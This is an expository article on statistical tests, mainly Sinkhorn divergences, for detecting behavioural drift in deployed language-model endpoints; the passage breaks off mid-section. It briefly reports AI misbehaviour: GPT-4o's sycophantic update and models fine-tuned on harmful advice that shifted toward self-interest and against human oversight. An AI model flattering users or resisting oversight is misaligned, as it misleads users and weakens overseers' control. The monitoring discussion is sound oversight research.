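# Detecting behavioural drift in updated AI models with entropy-regularised optimal transport

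## What counts as a change in a deployed model's behaviour, and how can a statistical test find it?

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI model responds to the same inputs. Most users reach a large language model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it, and see only their prompts and the text that comes back. The provider can change the model, or the software that runs it, without changing the address or the model's name. Someone who suspects a change therefore has to use the outputs to judge whether today's responses could have come from the same source as last month's, a problem statisticians call two-sample testing. Some recent two-sample tests use entropy-regularised optimal transport, which looks for a way to move one set of observations onto another with little total movement. These tests share their logic, and most of their pitfalls, with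 much simpler ones.

A language model has no single response to a prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the software draws the next token at random, using probabilities that the model has computed. An endpoint's behaviour is therefore a conditional distribution,

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{settings}),$$

the probability of each possible response to a given prompt under given settings. Drift means that this distribution differs between two dates for at least some prompts. One strange answer does not qualify, since the unchanged model might have produced it with low probability. A new habit of opening with "Certainly" does qualify, even if nobody minds it.

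### What can move the distribution

The obvious cause is a change in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and validated their doubts, and the company began to roll it back three days later. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also change behaviour on subjects unrelated to those examples. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming data and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Providers also quantise models, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money.

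Behaviour can move while the weights stay put. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's text. When xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, the company blamed an unauthorised change that had got round its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. Sampling settings matter too, above all temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula: if the model assigns token $i$ the score $z_i$, the software picks that token at temperature $T$ with probability

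$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the model samples the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature $T=1$ and 88% of the time at $T=0.5$.

Infrastructure can also change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025: a routing error that hit 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour, a misconfiguration on servers running Google's TPU chips, and a compiler bug in the step that shortlists the most likely tokens. Even without faults, a model's token scores vary between identical requests, because other users' requests in the same processing batch affect the arithmetic and successive requests may land on different chips.

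Researchers disagree about this last kind of cause, partly because they define "change" differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that a two-sample test found large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concludes that differences in inference software can lead to false results. These results are false as evidence that the weights differ, but correct as evidence that the endpoints behave differently. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference in behaviour as a change, whatever its cause, because it can break an application or spoil a replication.

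Whether a test finds a change also depends on where one measures. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. All three were in the product, and the company found that its API, through which other software calls the model, was unaffected. A monitor that queried the API with its own fixed settings would therefore have correctly reported no change, even though users of the product saw one.

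None of these causes should be confused with a change in what users ask. Suppose an endpoint refuses 2% of coding questions and 20% of medical ones. If medical questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to three tenths, the overall refusal rate climbs from 3.8% to 7.4% with no change in the model at all. Gao and colleagues keep the two apart by writing $\pi(x)$ for the distribution of prompts and testing

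$$H_0:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x) = \pi(x)Q(y\mid x),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two response distributions. The same $\pi$ stands on both sides because the tester chooses the prompts and sends the same mix each time. The price is that the test can find only those changes that show up on the chosen prompts.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March to June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), shows how much the result depends on that choice. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. GPT-4 also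 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June.

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. This figure was widely repeated, and Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, put it in a *Fortune* headline. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and June GPT-4 nearly always answered "composite", so testing only primes had made a change of default guess look like a collapse in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capability stays the same.

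In the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 still scored 84%, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. This is probably because Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and many of those are even or end in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. Code generation results can mislead in a similar way. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%.

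The behaviour certainly differed between the two versions, but it is less clear why. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and they backed this with separate tests. This describes the pattern more generally but doesn't identify what OpenAI had altered. New weights and a new hidden instruction can produce the same outputs, so an outside observer may not be able to tell which one changed.

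Comparing a model at two dates also cannot show when a change happened, or whether it happened all at once. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) scored ChatGPT month by month in *ChatLog* and found that its results changed in steps. Its score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Across their tests, results stayed level in April and May, then moved again between June and July. A change point is a time at which the distribution behind a sequence changes. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, describes observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that follow $P$ up to time $\tau$ and $Q$ afterwards, where $\tau$, $P$ and $Q$ are all unknown.

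### A test on eight numbers

In the simpler case, the two dates are given. For example, someone might send an endpoint the same prompt four times in March and four times in June, and count the words in each reply.

- March: 14, 15, 15, 16
- June: 17, 18, 20, 21

The null hypothesis is that all eight replies come from one distribution. The test needs a statistic, a single number that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false. One choice is the gap between the two means, which here is 19 − 15 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, suppose that nothing changed. The labels "March" and "June" are then arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight numbers into two groups of four were equally likely. Only two of them, the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped, give a gap of 4 or more. The p-value is the share of divisions with a statistic at least as large as the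 observed one, which is 2/70, or about 0.029.

This is a permutation test. If testers reject the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05, they will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when something has changed. Realistic samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so testers shuffle the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times, and count the actual division as one more shuffle so that the 5% limit still holds exactly.

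A p-value of 0.029 is often misread as a 2.9% chance that the model is unchanged. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) describe their own test's output in roughly those terms in *You've Changed*. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, though it is often taken to cover several. Dima and colleagues compare many features of generated text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. With twenty independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

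The argument about arbitrary labels holds if the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all follow one distribution and none carries information about another. It also holds under the weaker condition of exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack, for example, are exchangeable but not independent. Replies to different prompts are not exchangeable. For this reason, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), who describe a system for monitoring live endpoints in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, shuffle replies only within each prompt and then add up the results.

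### When the average stands still

If the June replies instead have 10, 11, 19 and 20 words, their mean is 15, the same as in March. The gap between the means is zero, and all 70 divisions give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 1. More data with the same pattern would not help, because the means would still be equal.

A better statistic compares whole distributions. The energy distance is

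$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X, X'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $Y, Y'$ from $Q$. It sets the typical distance between the samples against the typical distances inside each. For ordinary distances between points, and distributions with finite means, it is zero only when $P=Q$. In the example the average distance across samples is 4.5 words; inside March it is 0.75 and inside June 4.75, counting each reply's zero distance to itself. So the energy distance is 9 − 0.75 − 4.75 = 3.5.

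The statistic reaches 3.5 in 14 of the 70 divisions, so the p-value is 0.20. It responds to the change, but four replies a side are too few for a small p-value. If each number occurred twice, giving eight replies a side, 206 of the 12,870 divisions would reach that value and the p-value would fall to 0.016. The test on means has no power to detect this change at any sample size.

The other standard choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two observations are:

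$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,k(X,X') - 2\,k(X,Y) + k(Y,Y')\,\bigr].$$

MMD uses a kernel, which measures similarity, where energy distance uses a distance, so its terms have the opposite signs. For any distance $\rho$ that keeps energy distance nonnegative, and any fixed point $o$, the kernel $k(x,y) = \tfrac12\{\rho(x,o)+\rho(y,o)-\rho(x,y)\}$ gives $\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$, as Song sets out. With this kernel and the same shuffles, the two tests reject in exactly the same cases. Kernels are attractive because they apply directly to text. Gao and colleagues' kernel, for example, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

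Benchmark scores are averages, so they can hide a change, as the mean word count did. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed, because new mistakes roughly cancelled out corrected ones. Some of the 27.9% is chance, but Chen and colleagues report no rerun of the same version on that exam to show how much. They did rerun GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey, where answers differed between runs of the same version on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between versions.

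Pooling topics has a similar effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on subtly harmful advice and probed seven dimensions of behaviour in a preliminary run. The overall score did not change, although the models had shifted clearly on self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. More generally, Song proves that if a summary of the observations has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on that summary alone can detect the change more often than its false alarm rate.

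Energy distance and MMD can detect changes that leave the average the same, but their distribution under the null hypothesis depends on the data, so each new comparison needs its own round of shuffling. A distribution-free statistic has the same null distribution whatever the data look like, usually provided they are continuous, so one threshold works for every model and prompt. In one dimension, ranks provide such a statistic. We can rank the eight word counts from shortest to longest and add up June's ranks. If nothing has changed, June is equally likely to get any set of four ranks, whether replies run to ten words or ten thousand. June's ranks sum to 26 in the first example, the largest possible total, and to 18 in the second, exactly the average under no change. This rank test therefore misses the second change, just as the test on means does. It also can't be applied directly to whole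 responses, which, unlike word counts, have no natural order. Multivariate ranks built from optimal transport are designed to solve this problem.

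## How does entropy-regularised optimal transport compare two samples?

Optimal transport measures how far apart two samples are by the minimum cost of rearranging one into the other. This cost can serve directly as a test statistic, without ranks, so it is the simpler place to start.

Suppose the first sample has points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and the second has points $y_1,\dots,y_m$ with weights $b_1,\dots,b_m$. Each set of weights sums to one, so in an ordinary sample of $n$ responses every weight is $1/n$. A cost $C_{ij}$ gives the price of moving one unit of mass from $x_i$ to $y_j$, and the usual choices are the distance $\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$ and its square. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers $\pi_{ij}$, the mass that travels from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Row $i$ must sum to $a_i$, because all the mass at $x_i$ has to go somewhere, and column $j$ must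 sum to $b_j$. The transport cost is the total for the cheapest such plan:

$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}.$$

On a line, with either of these costs, matching the points in order is always an optimal plan. This matches the March replies of 14, 15, 15 and 16 words with the June replies of 10, 11, 19 and 20 words. Each matched pair differs by four words, so the transport cost is 4 with distance and 16 with squared distance, even though the two samples have the same mean. The matching depends only on ranks, a property that the multivariate ranks extend.

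In several dimensions, the points have no natural order to match them by, so finding the plan means solving a linear program. This takes on the order of $n^3\log n$ operations for $n$ points in each sample, according to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018). The best plan can also change abruptly when the data change only slightly. If one sample has points at two opposite corners of a square and the other has points at the remaining two, both ways of pairing them move the points the same total distance, and a tiny shift in one point can make one pairing better.

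### Adding the entropy term

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, dealt with both problems by adding a term that rewards plans for being spread out. In the form that most later work uses, the regularised cost is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,|\,P\otimes Q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,|\,P\otimes Q)=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{a_ib_j}.$$

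Here $P\otimes Q$ is the plan that sends a share $b_j$ of every point's mass to $y_j$, regardless of cost. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero for that plan and positive for every other. The regularisation parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from $P\otimes Q$.

The solution has a simple form, which Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, derives with Lagrange multipliers. Give row $i$ a multiplier $f_i$ and column $j$ a multiplier $g_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi_{ij}$ to zero, and letting the multipliers absorb a constant, gives

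$$C_{ij}+\varepsilon\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{a_ib_j}-f_i-g_j=0,$$

and solving for $\pi_{ij}$ gives

$$\pi_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j,\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon},\quad u_i=a_ie^{f_i/\varepsilon},\quad v_j=b_je^{g_j/\varepsilon}.$$

We compute the table $K$ directly from the data, so the only unknowns are the $n$ row factors $u_i$ and the $m$ column factors $v_j$, which makes $n+m$ unknowns instead of $nm$. Because exponentials are positive, every point sends at least a little mass to every target.

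Papers use different conventions, which matters when copying a value of $\varepsilon$ from one of them. Some subtract $\varepsilon$ times the entropy of the plan and leave out the product $P\otimes Q$. Peyré shows that this gives the same plan and shifts the value by a constant, which is $2\varepsilon\log n$ for two samples of $n$ equally weighted points. *Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Ma, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) uses half the squared distance as the cost, so its $\varepsilon=1$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=2$ with the full squared distance. In every version $\varepsilon$ has the units of the cost. Multiplying all the data by 10 multiplies squared distances by 100, so $\varepsilon$ must also be multiplied by 100 to keep the same plan.

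### The Sinkhorn iterations

The row and column sums determine the factors. Row $i$ sums to $a_i$ when

$$u_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_jK_{ij}v_j},$$

and column $j$ sums to $b_j$ when

$$v_j=\frac{b_j}{\sum_iu_iK_{ij}}.$$

Each formula depends on the result of the other, so the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a guess for $v$ and alternates between them. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes this as renormalising the rows and columns in turn. Correcting the columns makes the row sums slightly wrong again, but the error shrinks each time.

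A case with two points a side is small enough to do by hand. Let $P$ put weight ½ on each of the points 0 and 1, and let $Q$ be a copy shifted by 0.2, with points 0.2 and 1.2. With squared cost and $\varepsilon=1$,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&1.44\\0.64&0.04\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0.961&0.237\\0.527&0.961\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $v=(1,1)$, the rows of $K$ sum to 1.198 and 1.488, so $u=(0.417,\,0.336)$. The columns now sum to 0.578 and 0.422 when both should be 0.5, so $v=(0.865,\,1.186)$. That completes one round and leaves the rows at 0.464 and 0.536. After a second round they sum to 0.492 and 0.508, and after a third to 0.498 and 0.502. Each round cuts the error to about a fifth, and the plan settles at

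$$\pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.366&0.134\\0.134&0.366\end{pmatrix}.$$

Most of the mass goes to the shifted copy of its own point, but 27% goes to the shifted copy of a different point, which would not happen without regularisation. The transport term is 0.309 and the KL term is 0.111, so their sum, $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)$, is about 0.42.

### Correcting for the cost of staying put

Comparing the points 0 and 1 with themselves should give zero. At $\varepsilon=1$ the best plan is the same table as before, because the shift changed only the row and column factors. The movement term is 0.269 and the KL term is again 0.111, so the total is about 0.38. Almost all of the 0.42 is therefore present even without a shift.

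Subtracting a fixed offset would not be enough. Suppose that $Q$ collapses to a single point at 0.5. Only one plan is possible, with a transport cost of 0.25 and a KL term of zero. The regularised cost between $P$ and $Q$ is therefore lower than between $P$ and itself, and a monitor that relied on it could score a model that had started giving one bland average answer as closer to the original than an unchanged model would be. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, found the same shrinkage when they adjusted one distribution to minimise its regularised cost to another. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the adjusted distribution tends to a single point, at the other distribution's median for distance and at its mean for squared distance.

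The Sinkhorn divergence removes this bias by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

For the shifted copy this gives 0.42 − 0.19 − 0.19 = 0.04, which is the unregularised cost, $0.2^2$. For the collapsed distribution, whose cost to itself is zero, it gives 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06. The correction also cancels the constant by which the two conventions for the entropy term differ. Other differences between papers remain. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) doubles the formula and counts only the cost of movement, which gives 0.08 for the shifted copy.

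The divergence is exactly 0.04 partly because the example is a shift. With squared cost, shifting a distribution by $t$ adds exactly $\lVert t\rVert^2$ to the cost of every plan between the original and the shifted copy, so the divergence equals $\lVert t\rVert^2$ for any value of $\varepsilon$. When a distribution changes shape, the divergence generally depends on $\varepsilon$.

Researchers at first used the correction because it seemed to work. Feydy and colleagues then proved that, for distributions on a bounded region and with distance or squared distance as the cost, $S_\varepsilon(P,Q)$ is never negative and is zero only when $P=Q$, for every positive $\varepsilon$. Their proof rests on convexity. The function $F(P)=-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)$ is strictly convex, and $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)$ is convex in each of its two arguments, so it lies above its tangents at $(P,P)$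 and $(Q,Q)$. Adding the two tangent inequalities gives

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\bigl\langle P-Q,\ \nabla F(P)-\nabla F(Q)\bigr\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets integrate the difference in slopes against the difference between the distributions. For a strictly convex function, the right-hand side is positive unless $P=Q$.

The result also covers cosine distance, the usual measure for embeddings, which are vectors that represent pieces of text. The cosine distance between two vectors of length one is half their squared Euclidean distance (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026, *FlashSinkhorn*).

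This theorem makes the divergence usable for detecting drift, because it is above zero whenever the two distributions differ. But two finite samples from the same distribution also give a positive value, so the test still needs to be calibrated, by shuffling or a similar method, as tests based on energy distance and MMD do.

### What happens as ε shrinks or grows

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the KL term loses its weight and the plan concentrates on the cheapest routes. The self-costs vanish, and the Sinkhorn divergence becomes the unregularised transport cost. In the other direction, a large $\varepsilon$ forces the plan towards $P\otimes Q$, which pairs points without regard to cost. The regularised cost then becomes the average cost over all pairs, and

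$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)\ \to\ \mathbb{E}\,C(X,Y)-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,C(X,X')-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,C(Y,Y').$$

When the cost is distance, this limit is half the energy distance. When the cost is squared distance, expanding the squares leaves only $\lVert\mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y\rVert^2$, the squared difference of the means. Both limits are kernel distances of the MMD type, with kernel $-C/2$, but the second kernel is very poor because it detects only differences in means. The word counts from March and June show how much information this loses.

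| June replies (words) | Cost | Limit as ε → 0 | Limit as ε → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 18, 20, 21 | distance | 4 | 2.75 |
| 17, 18, 20, 21 | squared distance | 17 | 16 |
| 10, 11, 19, 20 | distance | 4 | 1.75 |
| 10, 11, 19, 20 | squared distance | 16 | 0 |

The theorem of Feydy and colleagues concerns finite $\varepsilon$, so the zero in the last row does not contradict it, but the divergence can become very small when $\varepsilon$ is large. For example, stretching the earlier points 0 and 1 to −0.5 and 1.5 leaves the mean at 0.5. With squared cost, the Sinkhorn divergence between the two pairs is 0.25 in the limit of small $\varepsilon$, 0.29 at $\varepsilon=1$, 0.056 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 0.0056 at $\varepsilon=100$. From there on it falls in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Chance differences between sample means do not shrink in the same way. Two samples of 50 draws from the points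 0 and 1 have a squared difference of means of 0.01 on average, which is more than the divergence at $\varepsilon=100$.

With squared distance, raising $\varepsilon$ to make the computation faster and steadier therefore moves the comparison towards a test on means, or on mean embeddings if the data are text. Plain distance avoids this because, even in the limit of large $\varepsilon$, it still responds to any difference between the distributions. It is less convenient, though, since the fast GPU method of Ye and colleagues works for squared and cosine distance but not for plain distance.

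At the small end, the correction also brings the divergence closer to the transport cost. Genevay and colleagues showed that $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ exceeds the unregularised cost by at most about $2\varepsilon d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in dimension $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For squared cost and sufficiently smooth densities, Peyré gives the expansion

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)-\tfrac{d\varepsilon}{2}\log(\pi\varepsilon)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigl(H(P)+H(Q)\bigr)+O(\varepsilon^2),$$

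where $H(P)$ is the integral of the density times its logarithm, and the $\pi$ inside the logarithm is the number, not the plan. The self-costs contain the same terms in $\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Subtracting half of each removes them, leaving an error of order $\varepsilon^2$.

### Running time and numerical stability

One Sinkhorn round passes over the whole table $K$, so it takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, as does computing an MMD. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that Sinkhorn iteration approximates the unregularised cost in time nearly proportional to the size of the table.

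The number of rounds needed depends on $\varepsilon$. For the points 0 and 1, each round eventually multiplies the error by $\tanh^2(1/2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.21 at $\varepsilon=1$, as in the hand calculation, but 0.9998 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Two isolated points are a hard case because they have no neighbouring points through which the plan could adjust gradually. On data in the unit square, with distance as the cost and $\varepsilon$ at least 0.05, Feydy and colleagues found 10 or 20 rounds more than enough. The general guarantee is weaker: Wang (2026), in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis*, proved that the error in the row and column sums falls at least as fast as $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. For certain tables containing zeros, it falls no faster than that.

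Small values of $\varepsilon$ also cause trouble with rounding. In single precision, which GPUs commonly use, a computer stores $e^{-104}$ as zero. If every target costs more than $104\varepsilon$ to reach from some point, that point's whole row of $K$ is zero and the algorithm divides by zero. The remedy is to work with $f$ and $g$ in place of $u$ and $v$:

$$f_i=-\varepsilon\log\sum_jb_j\exp\!\left(\frac{g_j-C_{ij}}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

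with the matching formula for $g_j$. Before taking exponentials, the software subtracts the largest exponent in the row, and afterwards it adds that exponent back. The largest term is then always $e^0=1$, so the sum cannot vanish. Peyré sets out this log-domain version in full. It fixes the arithmetic, but the slow convergence at small $\varepsilon$ remains.

The self-costs are quick to compute. Both sides of the problem are the same, so a symmetric update that averages the old and new values of $f$ usually converges in three steps. Feydy and colleagues report that a Sinkhorn divergence takes 20 to 50 times as long to compute in total as an MMD. Beyond about 10,000 points a side, the table no longer fits in a GPU's memory, and the software has to recompute entries as it needs them. Ye and colleagues noticed that the log-domain update is the same normalisation that a language model performs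 in its attention layers. They used the fast code written for attention to run the update up to 32 times faster than earlier methods of this kind.

For monitoring, the number of repetitions matters more than the size of each problem. A permutation test needs new Sinkhorn runs for every shuffle, whereas energy distance needs only new sums over a table of distances computed once. With 500 responses per side, running 20 rounds for the main cost and three for each of the two self-costs means processing about 6.5 million table entries. A thousand shuffles bring the total to 6.5 billion, which takes a modern GPU seconds. But Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that found repeated evaluations prohibitive at $n\approx70{,}000$.

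### How quickly samples approach the true value

Without regularisation, the transport cost between samples converges very slowly in high dimensions. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) gives the rates for squared cost and well-behaved densities. The expected cost between a sample of size $n$ and the distribution it came from, ideally zero, shrinks as $1/n$ in one dimension, $\log(n)/n$ in two and $n^{-2/d}$ in three or more. In 100 dimensions, going from 100 observations to 10,000 lowers it by only 9%, and halving it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much data. No other estimator of the cost does much better across all such distributions.

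With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, so four times the data halves it. Genevay and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\hat P_n,\hat Q_n)-\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)\bigr|=O\!\left(\frac{e^{\kappa/\varepsilon}}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(1+\varepsilon^{-\lfloor d/2\rfloor}\Bigr)\right),$$

where $\hat P_n$ and $\hat Q_n$ are the samples and $\kappa$ depends on the cost and the width of the data. For squared cost on a region of diameter one, $\kappa=5$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponential factor alone is then $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, and the bound is useless for any sample that anyone could collect.

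Later work greatly reduced the constant. *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (Mena and Weed, 2019) removed the exponential factor for squared cost and allowed unbounded data, provided the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For the Sinkhorn divergence itself, *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives an error of order $(1+\varepsilon^{-\lfloor d/2\rfloor})/\sqrt n$ on a region of diameter one. In ten dimensions at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ is still large, at about $10^5$.

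The dimension in these bounds need not be the number of coordinates, which is what helps most with embeddings. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes bounds that depend on the smaller of the two samples' intrinsic dimensions, where the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026) gives the sharpest version so far. It bounds the bias, the average error of the estimate, by a constant times $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/2}/\sqrt n$ for any $\alpha$ above that smaller dimension. If responses to one prompt vary in about three directions, the factor $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/2}$ is roughly 32 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, however many coordinates the embedding has.

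They also prove a bound that falls as $1/n$, but its constant is $\varepsilon^{-(4d+2)}$. Ignoring other constants, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ in two dimensions, this bound is smaller than the other only beyond about $10^{18}$ observations.

Regularised estimates converge faster, but to a different quantity from the unregularised transport cost. The gain disappears when $\varepsilon$ shrinks with $n$ to recover the unregularised cost. González-Sanz and colleagues show that the bound on the error then falls only as $n^{-1/(\alpha+2)}$, up to logarithms. Replacing the entropy term with a quadratic one improves this to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ for squared cost, so entropy is not obviously the best regulariser for that purpose. Drift detection does not need the unregularised cost, because at any fixed $\varepsilon$, $S_\varepsilon$ is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

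The rates are also a poor guide to how well a permutation test will work. Much of the error is an upward bias that is present even when nothing has changed, and the shuffled samples have it too, so it cannot cause false alarms by itself. Random variation around that bias does blur the comparison, but it can be bounded without reference to $\varepsilon$ or the dimension. González-Sanz and colleagues show that the variance of the regularised cost is at most $4\lVert c\rVert_\infty^2/n$, where $\lVert c\rVert_\infty$ is the largest possible cost. This helps to explain a result from Genevay and colleagues, who repeatedly drew pairs of samples from the same uniform distribution. They expected more variation at small $\varepsilon$, based on their theory, but observed much less when $\varepsilon$ was small and the dimension high. As predicted, the average divergence shrank more slowly with $n$ once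 $\varepsilon$ fell below 1, especially in higher dimensions.

A fixed threshold does not protect against false alarms. *Learning Sinkhorn divergences for supervised change point detection* (Ahad, Dyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that compares neighbouring windows of a data stream and reports a change whenever the divergence between them exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper warns that when the regularisation parameter is small and the data are high-dimensional, two windows from the same distribution can have a large divergence, so the detector will report changes that never happened.

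## How far are these tests distribution-free?

A fixed threshold would be safe if the null distribution were the same for all data, as it is for the ranks of continuous observations on a line. If $N$ such observations are i.i.d., their ranks are equally likely to be any of the $N!$ orderings of $1,\dots,N$. For any statistic that depends only on the ranks, we can therefore find the null distribution by counting orderings, before collecting any data.

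The rank sum is one such statistic, but it missed the change in the June replies of 10, 11, 19 and 20 words because their average rank had not moved. The energy distance between the ranks responds to this change. When the ranks are divided by eight, June holds 1/8, 2/8, 7/8 and 1, March holds the four values in between, and the energy distance is 0.1875. Of the 70 ways to split eight ranks into two groups of four, 30 give at least this value, so the p-value is 0.43. The energy distance between the word counts themselves gave a p-value of 0.20. Using ranks loses sensitivity here because they discard how far apart the counts are. With sixteen replies from each month in the same arrangement, though, the p-value for the ranks falls below 0.025, while the rank sum would still miss the difference.

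When June has the four longest replies, the energy distance between the ranks is 0.6875. Only 2 of the 70 ways to split the eight ranks into two groups of four give a distance that large. The next possible value is 0.5, and 4 of the 70 splits (5.7%) give at least that. So 0.6875 is the threshold at the 5% level for every comparison of four continuous observations with four others, whatever is being measured.

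### Matching the data to points in a cube

When several numbers describe each response, one could rank each coordinate separately, but the null distribution would then depend on how the coordinates vary together. Deb and Sen (2019), in *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation*, start instead from the fact that ranking on a line is a transport problem. The ranks $\sigma(1),\dots,\sigma(N)$ are the shuffle of $1,\dots,N$ that minimises

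$$\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl|X_i-\frac{\sigma(i)}{N}\Bigr|^2 .$$

Expanding the square shows that this is the same as maximising $\sum_i\sigma(i)X_i$, which is largest when the largest observation gets the largest rank, the second-largest observation gets the second-largest rank, and so on.

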